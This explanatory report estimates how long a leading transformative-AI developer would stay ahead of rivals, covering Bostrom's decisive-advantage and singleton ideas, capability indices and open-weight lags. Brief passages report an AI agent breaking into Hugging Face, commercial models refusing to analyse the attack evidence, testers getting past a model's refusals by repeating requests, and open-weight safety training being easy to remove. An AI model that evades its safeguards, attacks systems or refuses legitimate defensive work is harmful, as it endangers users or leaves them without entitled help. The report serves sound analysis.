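# How long the first developer of transformative AI would stay ahead of its rivals

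## The question and the terms it needs

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence able to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, for instance by doing most research work. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, expects such systems to exist by 2028, according to its policy paper *2028* (2026). This report is about how long it would take others to build transformative AI after the first developer does. That time is the *lead window*, measured from when the leader reaches a given capability to when a named rival reaches it. The leader is the developer at the *frontier*, the highest level of AI capability anyone has reached at a given date. A follower is any developer behind the leader that is trying to catch up.

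The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving. Holden Karnofsky gave two definitions in Open Philanthropy's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The rough one is AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. Under the detailed one, a system qualifies in any of these ways:

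- it can do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition
- it can do, at roughly human cost, the tasks behind most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages as of 2016
- it is itself the driving technology, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be

An AI that excelled only at science could count as transformative without being a superintelligence, an intellect far better than humans in virtually every domain. Readers tend to imagine a smaller change than Karnofsky meant. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser blamed this on loose talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than the effect of the Black Death or the two world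 wars.

The detailed definition is more useful for timing a race because it is based on abilities, which are easier to date, at least in principle. Effects on the scale of the industrial revolution might take years to show, so if the window opened with them, its start would not be clear until long afterwards.

### How a model comes to exist, and who can hold one

A frontier model is one at or near the frontier. Like other current AI models, it is a very large network of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is a number called a *weight*, and training adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of training. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands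 of specialised chips. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is not yet good at any particular job. In post-training, the developer refines it with chosen examples and by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones.

Capability has three main inputs: compute (the chips and the calculations done on them), data, and methods (the accumulated know-how about what to train and how). Anthropic calls compute the most important of these and argues that it also improves methods, because a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments. Compute also matters after training, since many recent gains have come from letting a model work on a problem for longer before it answers, which uses more compute per question. A developer that can run a hundred times as many copies of a model as its rival therefore has an advantage even if their models are identical.

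Training produces a model's weights, which are stored in a computer file. Developers of *closed* models keep the file on their own machines and let customers send requests to the model. Developers of *open-weight* models publish the file, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Publication helps researchers and smaller firms a good deal, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run it where no one is monitoring them.

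### Three rivals with three clocks

"Others" could mean another leading American company, a Chinese developer, or anyone with an open-weight model. Suppose a leader reaches some capability in January, an American competitor reaches it in March, a Chinese laboratory in October, and an open-weight model the following July. The leader's window is two months over the American competitor, nine over the Chinese laboratory, and eighteen over users of open-weight models. In May of the first year, someone who said the lead was over and someone who said it would last for months more could both be right, because they could mean different rivals.

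An American competitor buys chips in the same market as the leader, hires from largely the same pool of researchers and is subject to the same government. It puts mostly commercial pressure on the leader. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of competing laboratories, starts from the industry's objection to restraint, which is that a company may lose commercial leadership to a rival if it slows its research. The US government could in principle slow every American company at once, but it cannot do that to a foreign one. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The paper argues that the accord's audits can lower risk by encouraging safety work but do not reduce what each laboratory stands to gain by speeding up.

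American domestic rules don't bind a Chinese developer, but it has to work around US export controls on advanced chips. Competition between American and Chinese developers has military and political stakes as well as commercial ones. In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months" and thought that tighter policy could extend it to between 12 and 24 months. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories and campaigns for those policies, so its paper is advocacy by an interested party as well as an estimate.

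The open-weight clock stops only when a developer chooses to publish a comparable model, which in theory might never happen. Once the model is published, any government, company, criminal group or hobbyist with enough chips can run it. For a time, many observers could treat the Chinese and open-weight clocks as one because Chinese laboratories often published their weights. Anthropic reports that these laboratories now seem to be keeping their best models proprietary. If that continues, a Chinese developer could catch up with the leader well before the public has a comparable model.

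A window also belongs to a particular capability. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a model can match a rival's at writing software and still be worse in other fields or overall. Developers also seem to work on their weak spots. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) found that they improved more in the categories where they had trailed the frontier, with an estimated coefficient of 0.48 and a standard error of about 0.12. A leader may therefore lose its margin fastest where it is widest, while keeping some margin overall.

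### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom did the most to shape the modern form of this question. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he asked whether one AI project might get so far ahead that it could dictate the future. He called this a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. A project with such an advantage might then suppress its competitors and form a *singleton*, his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

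In his account, whether a project could get that far depends on how long its lead over the next project is compared with the *takeoff*, the period in which AI that does AI research speeds up AI progress. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and none will gain a decisive lead. For lengths in between, either outcome is possible.

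To gauge plausible gaps, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important. The dates and gaps below are from his book. The last column uses his dates to show how much longer the next country took.

| Technology | First | Second | Approximate gap | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months | United Kingdom, 1952 |
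| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 (or 1955) | 36 months | United Kingdom, 1957 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month | China, 2003 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months | United Kingdom, 1968 (missiles bought from the US) |
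| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months | United Kingdom, 1979 |

Bostrom concluded that lags of a few months to a few years are typical. Espionage and published information often helped the second country, and seeing that something could be done encouraged others to try. He also acknowledged that the dates are somewhat arbitrary. For example, the Soviet Union tested a device with some fusion reactions in 1953 and a "true" fusion bomb in 1955. The 36-month figure for the fusion bomb fits only the later test, and counting the earlier one makes the lead much shorter.

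The six races are weak evidence about AI companies because they were all between the same two superpowers and all involved building large physical things. Bostrom thought mathematical inventions might be a closer comparison. His example is public-key cryptography, the basis of much secure communication online. Academics discovered two of its central ideas in 1976 and 1978, and it later emerged that cryptographers in a British government agency had known them since the early 1970s. The agency's lead lasted years, and the academics did not know they were in a race.

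A modest lead could still become decisive if progress speeds up along the way. Bostrom imagined a takeoff lasting one year, with the leader six months ahead. The leader takes nine months to reach the point where its AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else combined, and another three to get from there to strong superintelligence. When the leader finishes, the follower is at month six, three months short of the point where its own progress would take off. The lead is still six months, but it now amounts to a much larger gap in capability.

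Much of the argument since then has been about whether anything so abrupt is likely. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* answers an objection its author had heard several times. The objection is that sudden jumps in technology are very rare, that one project is unlikely to out-innovate the rest of the world combined, and that growth should instead spread across many projects through trade and theft, as it did in the industrial revolution. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a similar objection in the comments under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book. He noted that even if its productivity rose 10,000-fold, a team with a billion-dollar budget would produce only a modest fraction of world output. He thought a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets taken by force than to seize everyone else's.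 But he agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could be decisive, especially if they took the world by surprise.

The atomic bomb gives the sceptics some support, since the United States did not come to dominate the world despite holding its second-longest lead in the table. Commenters in the same reading group disagreed about why. One thought the United States could have dominated the world if it had been willing to bomb Soviet cities in the first year. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing a huge territory, much of its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities would not have defeated it.

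More recently, RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* dropped the idea of a single threshold. It examines when economic feedback turns a temporary technological lead into a lasting one, with differences that widen until the follower can no longer contest the leader's position. Some routes to a lasting lead do not require AI to improve itself. On this view, the follower could match the leader's original capability and still be permanently worse off.

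### Aschenbrenner and the value of a month

Ten years after Bostrom's book, the argument had moved from philosophy to national security. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States and its allies must reach superintelligence well ahead of China. In the military part of his case, he compared a lead of one to three years to the technological edge that let the American-led coalition destroy Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war in 1991. He thought a lead of only months could be enough if AI progress became explosive.

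The other part is about safety. "Every month of lead will matter for safety too," Aschenbrenner wrote. He expected a developer only two months ahead to race through the most dangerous period with no margin, for fear of the other side getting there first. A developer two years ahead could give up part of its lead for safety, for example by delaying for six months in the middle of the takeoff or moving a large share of its compute from making the AI more capable to making it trustworthy. He doubted that a treaty could substitute for a lead, because cheating would be too easy and too tempting, at least until one side had clearly won.

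The two-month and two-year cases are judgments with no model behind them. If a few months are decisive, a country that is falling behind has a strong reason to attack the leader's data centres before the gap widens, so a longer lead gives the leader more time only if the rival doesn't act to end it. Aschenbrenner concedes in a note that the incentive to attack will be large.

Still, the basic point about safety does not depend on his views about China. The window limits how long a careful leader could slow down before a rival takes the lead. In an illustrative model in Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, a leader that halts alone with its follower six months behind is caught after 12 months. Under those assumptions, a leader that stopped alone to do 18 months of safety research would be caught before it finished. The leader also cannot count on its rivals to match its slowdown. In the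 model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, when one laboratory adopts the slower pace that would suit them all, its rivals slow only part of the way. The time available therefore depends on the nearest rival that does not slow down too. A company two years ahead of China but two months ahead of an American competitor has about two years to slow down if that competitor joins it, and very little time if it does not.

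## Ways of measuring a lead, and how they come apart

When someone says that one developer is six months ahead of another, they could be measuring the lead in any of several ways, and these measures do not always change together. The first three below come from Gan's model of a leader and a follower, which separates them.

- The *capability gap* is the leader's score minus the follower's on the same date. Its unit is points.
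- The *calendar lag* is the time since the leader stood where the follower stands today.
- The *catch-up time* is the number of months for which the leader could stop, starting now, and still be ahead.
- The *private lead* is the part of a lead that outsiders cannot see, because the leader has not released its best models.

Gan's fourth concept is keeping the lead, which means staying ahead at every date until the leader reaches the top of the capability scale. A leader can start far ahead and still fail to do this.

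The calendar lag and the lead window are easy to confuse because, on the day a follower reaches a capability, its calendar lag equals the lead window for that capability. A lag measured today therefore describes a window that has just closed. The window for the leader's newest capability is still open, so its length is not yet known.

In an invented example, the leader scores 100 at the start and improves faster and faster, and the follower repeats the leader's path exactly six months later. The lag stays at six months while the gap between their scores grows.

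| Month | Leader's score | Follower's score | Capability gap | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 104 | 100 | 4 points | 6 months |
| 12 | 110 | 104 | 6 points | 6 months |
| 18 | 118 | 110 | 8 points | 6 months |
| 24 | 128 | 118 | 10 points | 6 months |

The follower's gap in points grows, but its lag in months stays the same. Suppose the leader stops at month 24. If the follower can continue along the same path without help, it catches up six months later. If it has been learning from the leader, it has less left to learn as it gets closer, so it takes longer, as in Gan's model. If the leader has an unreleased model three months ahead of its public one, the true lag is nine months, but the numbers in the table stay the same.

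### From a score to a number of months

To compute a lag, an analyst finds the first date on which a leader's model scored at least as high as the follower's, and subtracts that date from the follower's release date. The score usually combines many *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. One example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI.

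The Chinese company Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026. It scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's data from that spring. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025, scored 153.5. If Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model to pass Kimi K2.6's score, the lag was five months. When Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro was about six points ahead of it, at 157.7. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. This widened the gap to almost eight points but lengthened the lag by only three days.

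### How the ECI puts models on one scale

A single benchmark is not much use for following a race over several years. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to *saturate* within one to three years, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum. Two models released years apart may never have taken the same test. The ECI gets around this with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of tests and the ability of test-takers together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

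expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, its ECI, and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. When the two are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope, α, controls how quickly the score changes around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

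A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. Models scored on several benchmarks link those benchmarks to one another. The original version, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The fit does not use release dates or compute. The scores determine only relative positions, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by convention.

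Epoch AI now reports each ECI score with a 90% credible interval. If the formula is right, there is a 90% probability, given the data, that the model's capability lies within that interval. The two anchor models have no interval, and the other models' intervals describe their positions relative to those two. The intervals don't account for the possibility that the formula is wrong, for instance because capability is not a single number. Ho and colleagues accept that it is not, and say they treated it as one for simplicity.

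The intervals are wide compared with the gaps between models. Kimi K2.6's ran from 148.4 to 159.3 in the spring data, a range that includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the cheaper version of GPT-5.5 Pro. These intervals alone can't show which lags are plausible, because an error in the estimated difficulty of a benchmark shifts the scores of all the models that took it. Epoch AI therefore resampled the benchmark scores many times, refitted the index each time and compared the models within each refit. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the refits. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it calculated how long ago the best closed model had last been one that an open-weight model had now caught up with. The average was four months. With the same models and scores, requiring the open-weight model's central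 estimate to be strictly higher raised the average to six months.

Points are harder to interpret than months. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) contrasts the ECI with the *time horizon* from the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The ECI's units don't correspond to a real-world quantity like this, which lets it combine many more benchmarks but makes its scores less interpretable. When the ECI launched, Epoch AI found that five points corresponded to about a doubling of the time horizon. By that rough conversion, the average gap of eight points in early 2026 would mean a time horizon about three times as long.

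According to *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, the distances between ECI scores, like those between IQ scores, come from modelling assumptions. This is a bigger problem for the capability gap than for the calendar lag, because stretching part of the scale would change the gaps there but not which model passed which, or when. The order also seems fairly robust. *Messier* (2026) fitted a simpler item response model to a separate collection of results and ranked 74 models much as the ECI does, with a rank correlation of 0.84. That still leaves room for disagreement near the frontier, where models are close together and the order matters most.

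### Sources of error

Followers may do better on tests that they can prepare for. *How far behind are open models?* compared nine public benchmarks with eight private ones, whose questions are not public. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten on the private ones. Different tests measure different skills, so preparation may not explain the whole difference. But Epoch AI also thinks that open-weight developers optimise harder for public benchmarks, so its own estimate of the lag may be too low. The dispute over the US government's evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek is also partly about the choice of tests.

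Saturation hides differences between the best models. By the formula above, moving from an ECI of 145 to 150 adds 24 percentage points to the expected score on ARC-AGI, while moving from 160 to 165 adds about three. A few mistakes in the answer key could outweigh a difference that small. Harder questions help, but *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off in writing them. A benchmark with 1,000 questions of similar difficulty is very sensitive, but only over a narrow range of ability. Spreading those questions over many difficulties widens the range but leaves few at any one level, which makes the results noisier.

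Because models are released at intervals, a small difference in score can also change the measured lag by months. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came out on April 7, 2026 with an ECI of 149.94, just below GPT-5's 150.00. Measured against GPT-5, it was eight months behind. Had it scored a tenth of a point higher, it would have passed GPT-5 and been compared with a later model. Against Gemini 3 Pro, the lag would have been less than five months. Averaging over many days or models smooths out these jumps, but the lag for any single model is not very reliable to the nearest month.

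The measured lag also depends on which days the analyst checks. Between releases, a follower's lag grows by a day every day. If a new open-weight model arrives every two months and is always three months behind on release, the average lag over all days is four months.

Companies may also release a model long after building it, and they do not always release their strongest models. Even a published score for an unreleased model may not show how far ahead its developer is. *Epoch AI*, a page of notes by an outside writer, describes how Anthropic built its own version of the ECI with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few results link these benchmarks to the public data, so scores on Anthropic's version are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

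Finally, the size of the measured lead depends on the index used. The main alternative to the ECI is the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a weighted average of nine evaluations, in which knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each get a quarter of the weight. The firm chooses these weights, whereas the ECI uses the data to estimate how informative each benchmark is. The firm also changes the evaluations and weights as models improve. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in June that it had upgraded three evaluations, removed one and shifted weight towards tasks in which models act as agents.

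*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) used that June version to compute a lag for every open-weight model that had set a record among such models. Recent lags were about two to three and a half months. The best open model, GLM-5.2, matched GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored nine index points higher.

Comparing these lags with the four months on the ECI is misleading, even though the figures look close. The Artificial Analysis calculation requires the closed model to score at least as high as the open one, with no allowance for statistical uncertainty, so the six-month ECI figure is the nearer equivalent. Part of the remaining difference arises because one calculation uses only release days and the other averages over every day. The periods also differ slightly. Even so, a careful reader could conclude that the lag was either two months or six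 for roughly the same models in the same half-year.

Projections of when a lead will end have the same measurement problems. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) fitted a straight line to open-source models' shrinking lag on one index and extended it to zero, which it reached on that date. The post expressed doubt about the result and repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks. In mid-October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* still put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

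### When a rival can actually use the capability

A follower's model may match the leader's without giving a particular user the same abilities. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, distinguishes three delays. *Release-date lag* is the time between the releases of comparable models. *Substitution time* is how long it takes until a given actor can use a substitute that is adequate for a specific capability and period. *Deployed use* comes when the actor has turned that access into a working attack or defence.

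Moonshot's later model Kimi K3 shows how far apart the first two can be. The company offered access through its own servers on July 16, 2026 and published the weights 11 days later. It recommended running them on at least 64 specialised chips. Commey points out that for anyone without such equipment, being able to download the model is still far from being able to use it. A small hospital might wait for a smaller derivative, while a government with a data centre could run the model immediately.

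Substitution can also happen before a follower has caught up. A spy who steals the leader's weights does not need to wait for a rival model. Sometimes a weaker model is good enough. In July 2026, an autonomous agent broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. Commercial models refused to analyse the evidence because it contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines.

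Putting a capability to use takes longer still. An AI may find a software flaw and write a repair in minutes, but the repair protects nobody until people have checked and installed it. An attacker still has to choose a target, get in and stay hidden. Commey's model assumes that sophisticated adversaries need about a year on average to find a substitute and defenders about 17 months, but these are illustrative inputs, and he lists both among the quantities that still need measuring.

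### Level in mathematics, a year behind on long tasks

The definitions work least well when a follower is strong in one field and weak in another. Suppose a follower equals the leader in mathematics but is a year behind on long tasks that an AI must carry out on its own, and the leader gains 12 points a year in both. An index that weights the two equally shows a gap of six points, or six months. With three quarters of the weight on mathematics, the gap is three points, or three months. Neither figure matches the follower's lag in either field. Lambert (2026) similarly complains in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that treating the gap as one "distance" hides the capabilities that the models cover.

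Real models are uneven in this way too, though less so. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better at coding than expected from their overall capability and worse on a test involving images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about seven months behind at reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, compared with four months overall.

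Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives models separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For mathematics, it keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from its mathematics scores alone. A model might have a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160. Epoch AI scales each domain's scores to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they cannot show whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at programming.

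For the imaginary follower, the lead window in mathematics has closed, at least among released models, and the most recent window on long tasks was a year. The follower's model is already an adequate substitute for someone who wants help with a proof. But an AI that could do most research work would need to plan and run long projects as well as solve equations, so the one-year window is the better guide to when this follower might reach transformative AI. The follower could still catch up on long tasks in less than a year if its skill in mathematics carries over, or take longer if it has been relying on the leader's methods.

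## How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones

Open-weight models are the rivals whose lag is easiest to measure, because anyone can download and test them. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that since January 2023 they had trailed the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3) and 7 ECI points. Its estimates for early 2026 were slightly higher, at four months and 8 points.

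The rise from three months to four is weak evidence of a trend, because the newer estimate falls within the older one's interval and Epoch AI switched from averaging over levels of capability to averaging over days. The lag has also varied a lot. DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model from the summer of 2024 until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

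Four months is also generous to open-weight models, and Epoch AI's stricter comparison gave six. A rough check supports the longer lag. Epoch AI estimates that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of 8 points is about seven months of progress. Epoch AI's 2024 estimate, a lag of 5 to 22 months on benchmarks, is now out of date.

### Lags by domain

Cybersecurity has the most measurements of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking and defence abilities. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

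The four-month gap comes from 70 short tasks in skills such as reverse engineering and web exploitation. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on them as the best closed models from February. The seven-month gap comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network results as the weaker evidence because it has few such networks. A model that has the hacking skills may also stall because it cannot sustain a long plan.

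In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the same model similar to a four-month-old closed model in cybersecurity and to a six-month-old one overall. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer cybersecurity lag for its successor, GLM-5.3, using an Epoch AI index of about fifteen benchmarks. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model can build an exploit (a working attack on a software flaw), according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*.

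Lyptus Research used 291 hacking tasks to measure how long a task AI models can complete. According to The Decoder, Lyptus found open models about 5.7 months behind closed ones. The length of task that models can complete has also doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024, so the best open models could handle tasks roughly half as long as the best closed ones.

The seven-month lag in furniture assembly comes from an Epoch AI test that uses 60 photographs from three builds. By September 2026, the top score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months. If the rise was steady, a seven-month lag corresponds to a gap of about 36 percentage points.

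A domain's lag can differ from the general one partly because progress may come in jumps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Until an open model matches such a jump, its lag behind the new level grows by a month every month, even if it is improving. AISI warned that its July result did not predict whether open models would repeat those gains.

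Some tests also no longer separate the models. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 and three leading American models all scored at least 95% on three sets of competition mathematics problems. But on PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A general index includes both kinds of test.

The methods differ too. If Epoch AI's cyber figure comes from simply comparing scores, it should be compared with the general lag of six months, and those two figures differ little.

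### The case that the gap is closing

The most detailed case comes from *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis. They argue that no single set of benchmarks can cover the whole period, because developers saturate each set and move on. They divide the period into three eras: early scaling, reasoning models and agents. For each, they choose benchmarks typical of the time and measure how long open models took to match the era's first leading closed model.

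Cloutier and colleagues compare models on a combined score and conclude that the time open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones halves with each era. The reasoning era began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. DeepSeek's first R1 model scored 12.1 points lower, and an updated R1 closed the gap in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview's release. Catching up had taken about twice as long in the early scaling era. In the agent era, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

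The comparison covers only three eras, and its result depends on which model starts each one. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the firm's own tests, and open models took six months to pass it. If GPT-5.2 is the starting point instead of Opus 4.5, the catch-up time fell by about 30% rather than by half. The method also measures only how long open models take to match a particular closed model, and closed models keep improving in the meantime. By the time the updated R1 matched o1-preview, OpenAI had already released the stronger o3. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on their tests.

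In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open software, reports a gap of five ECI points on September 1, compared with the average of eight earlier in the year. Mozilla also fitted trends to METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task that models can complete. These were doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. Open models were about 4.4 months behind and would catch up in about 11 months if both rates continued.

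Extrapolations like this have a poor record. Doubleword's straight-line projection had the gap closing on December 3, 2026, but open-weight models still trailed on that date. When Doubleword averaged the lag over 18 benchmarks instead of using one index, it stayed nearly constant at just under five months.

### The case that it is widening

*How far behind are open models?* instead set a series of score thresholds for each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open model doing so. It assigned each delay to the open model's release date, so that thresholds no open model had yet crossed would not distort the comparison between years. On this measure, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and then grew, on both public and private benchmarks.

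Some of that gap may come from how the models are tested. People who run private tests often use outside hosting companies for Chinese models, to keep the questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. Testers also tend to try more closed models, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky high score. These biases could make the gap look too large in every year, but they would explain its growth only if they had become worse.

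The two sides disagree even about how long open models took to match o1. Cloutier and colleagues report that open models matched o1-preview in 8.5 months. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing* found that open models still had not caught up with the o1 advance after 11 months on WeirdML, a private test of unfamiliar machine-learning tasks. The SemiAnalysis set for that era included competition mathematics and difficult exam questions, which are easier to prepare for than WeirdML's tasks. The later study of thresholds also includes WeirdML among its benchmarks, so the two findings of a widening gap are not independent.

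Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting date. Cloutier and colleagues themselves describe a cycle in which a closed developer finds a new method and pulls ahead, and others then work out how to copy it. The lag was at a low point in that cycle in January 2025, so a trend measured from then is likely to rise, while one measured from 2023, when open models were much further behind, is likely to fall. The evidence better fits a lag that has fluctuated around four to six months since 2025 than one that has steadily grown or shrunk.

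### The gap in December 2026

On the day Doubleword's line reached zero, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

Amazon had released Ergo two days earlier. The French company Mistral had published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web. Amazon (2026) compared both with the leading Chinese and closed models. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed on its first attempt.

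| Model | DeepSWE (public coding test) | Amazon's private coding test | Terminal-Bench Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 71.3 | 85.3 | 61.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 71.2 | 80.8 | 67.9 |
| Ergo | 74.2 | 65.4 | 21.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 77.9 | 58.6 | 35.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 69.5 | 44.3 | 5.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 59.1 | 39.4 | 3.1 |

Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro beat both closed models on the public coding test, but the best open model was 20 points behind Opus 5.5 on Amazon's private test. The private tasks come from Amazon's own businesses. Amazon kept their data out of training, but its developers may still know that kind of work better than Moonshot's do, so Ergo's win over Kimi on that test needs independent confirmation. EconoTimes' *Amazon's Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reports that Ergo came fourth among open models and 32nd overall in a separate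 ranking of agents.

The science results look worst for open models, but they also show how much can change in a few months. GPT-5.5, one of the strongest models of the spring, scored 6.3% on the science test. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had far surpassed that score but was still about 32 points behind GPT-6 Astra.

### Weights that nobody can take back

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer block dangerous requests to copies that other people run, or ban those people from using them. The main safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which anyone with the weights can often undo.

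GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests, but it never refused when CAISI asked it to work as an agent and build exploits on ten benchmark tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

AISI therefore describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, who can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. But an open model can be dangerous without reaching the frontier. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but had not yet shipped them to users.

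Withholding the weights delays only people who have no other way to get a similar capability. In Commey's model, the capability that publication adds for a group, measured *t* years from now, is:

added capability = q × e^(−λt)

Here *q* is how useful the model is to the group, and λ is the rate at which the group finds substitutes. With Commey's illustrative rates, a sophisticated attacker has a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute after a year, and a defender has a 50% chance. If the model is equally useful to both, publishing it helps the defender more. Opportunistic criminals have almost no alternative, so they gain nearly the full *q*. Commey also includes a one-off penalty because nobody can recall the weights, and finds that either publishing or withholding can be better, depending on the assumed values.

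People who work with these models also disagree. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that hospitals can't adapt as fast as ransomware gangs, which can change their tactics in a week.

### The hardware needed to run them

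The largest open models need data-centre equipment. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 chips, and Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters. Users can rent access to such models without owning the equipment. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed Claude models.

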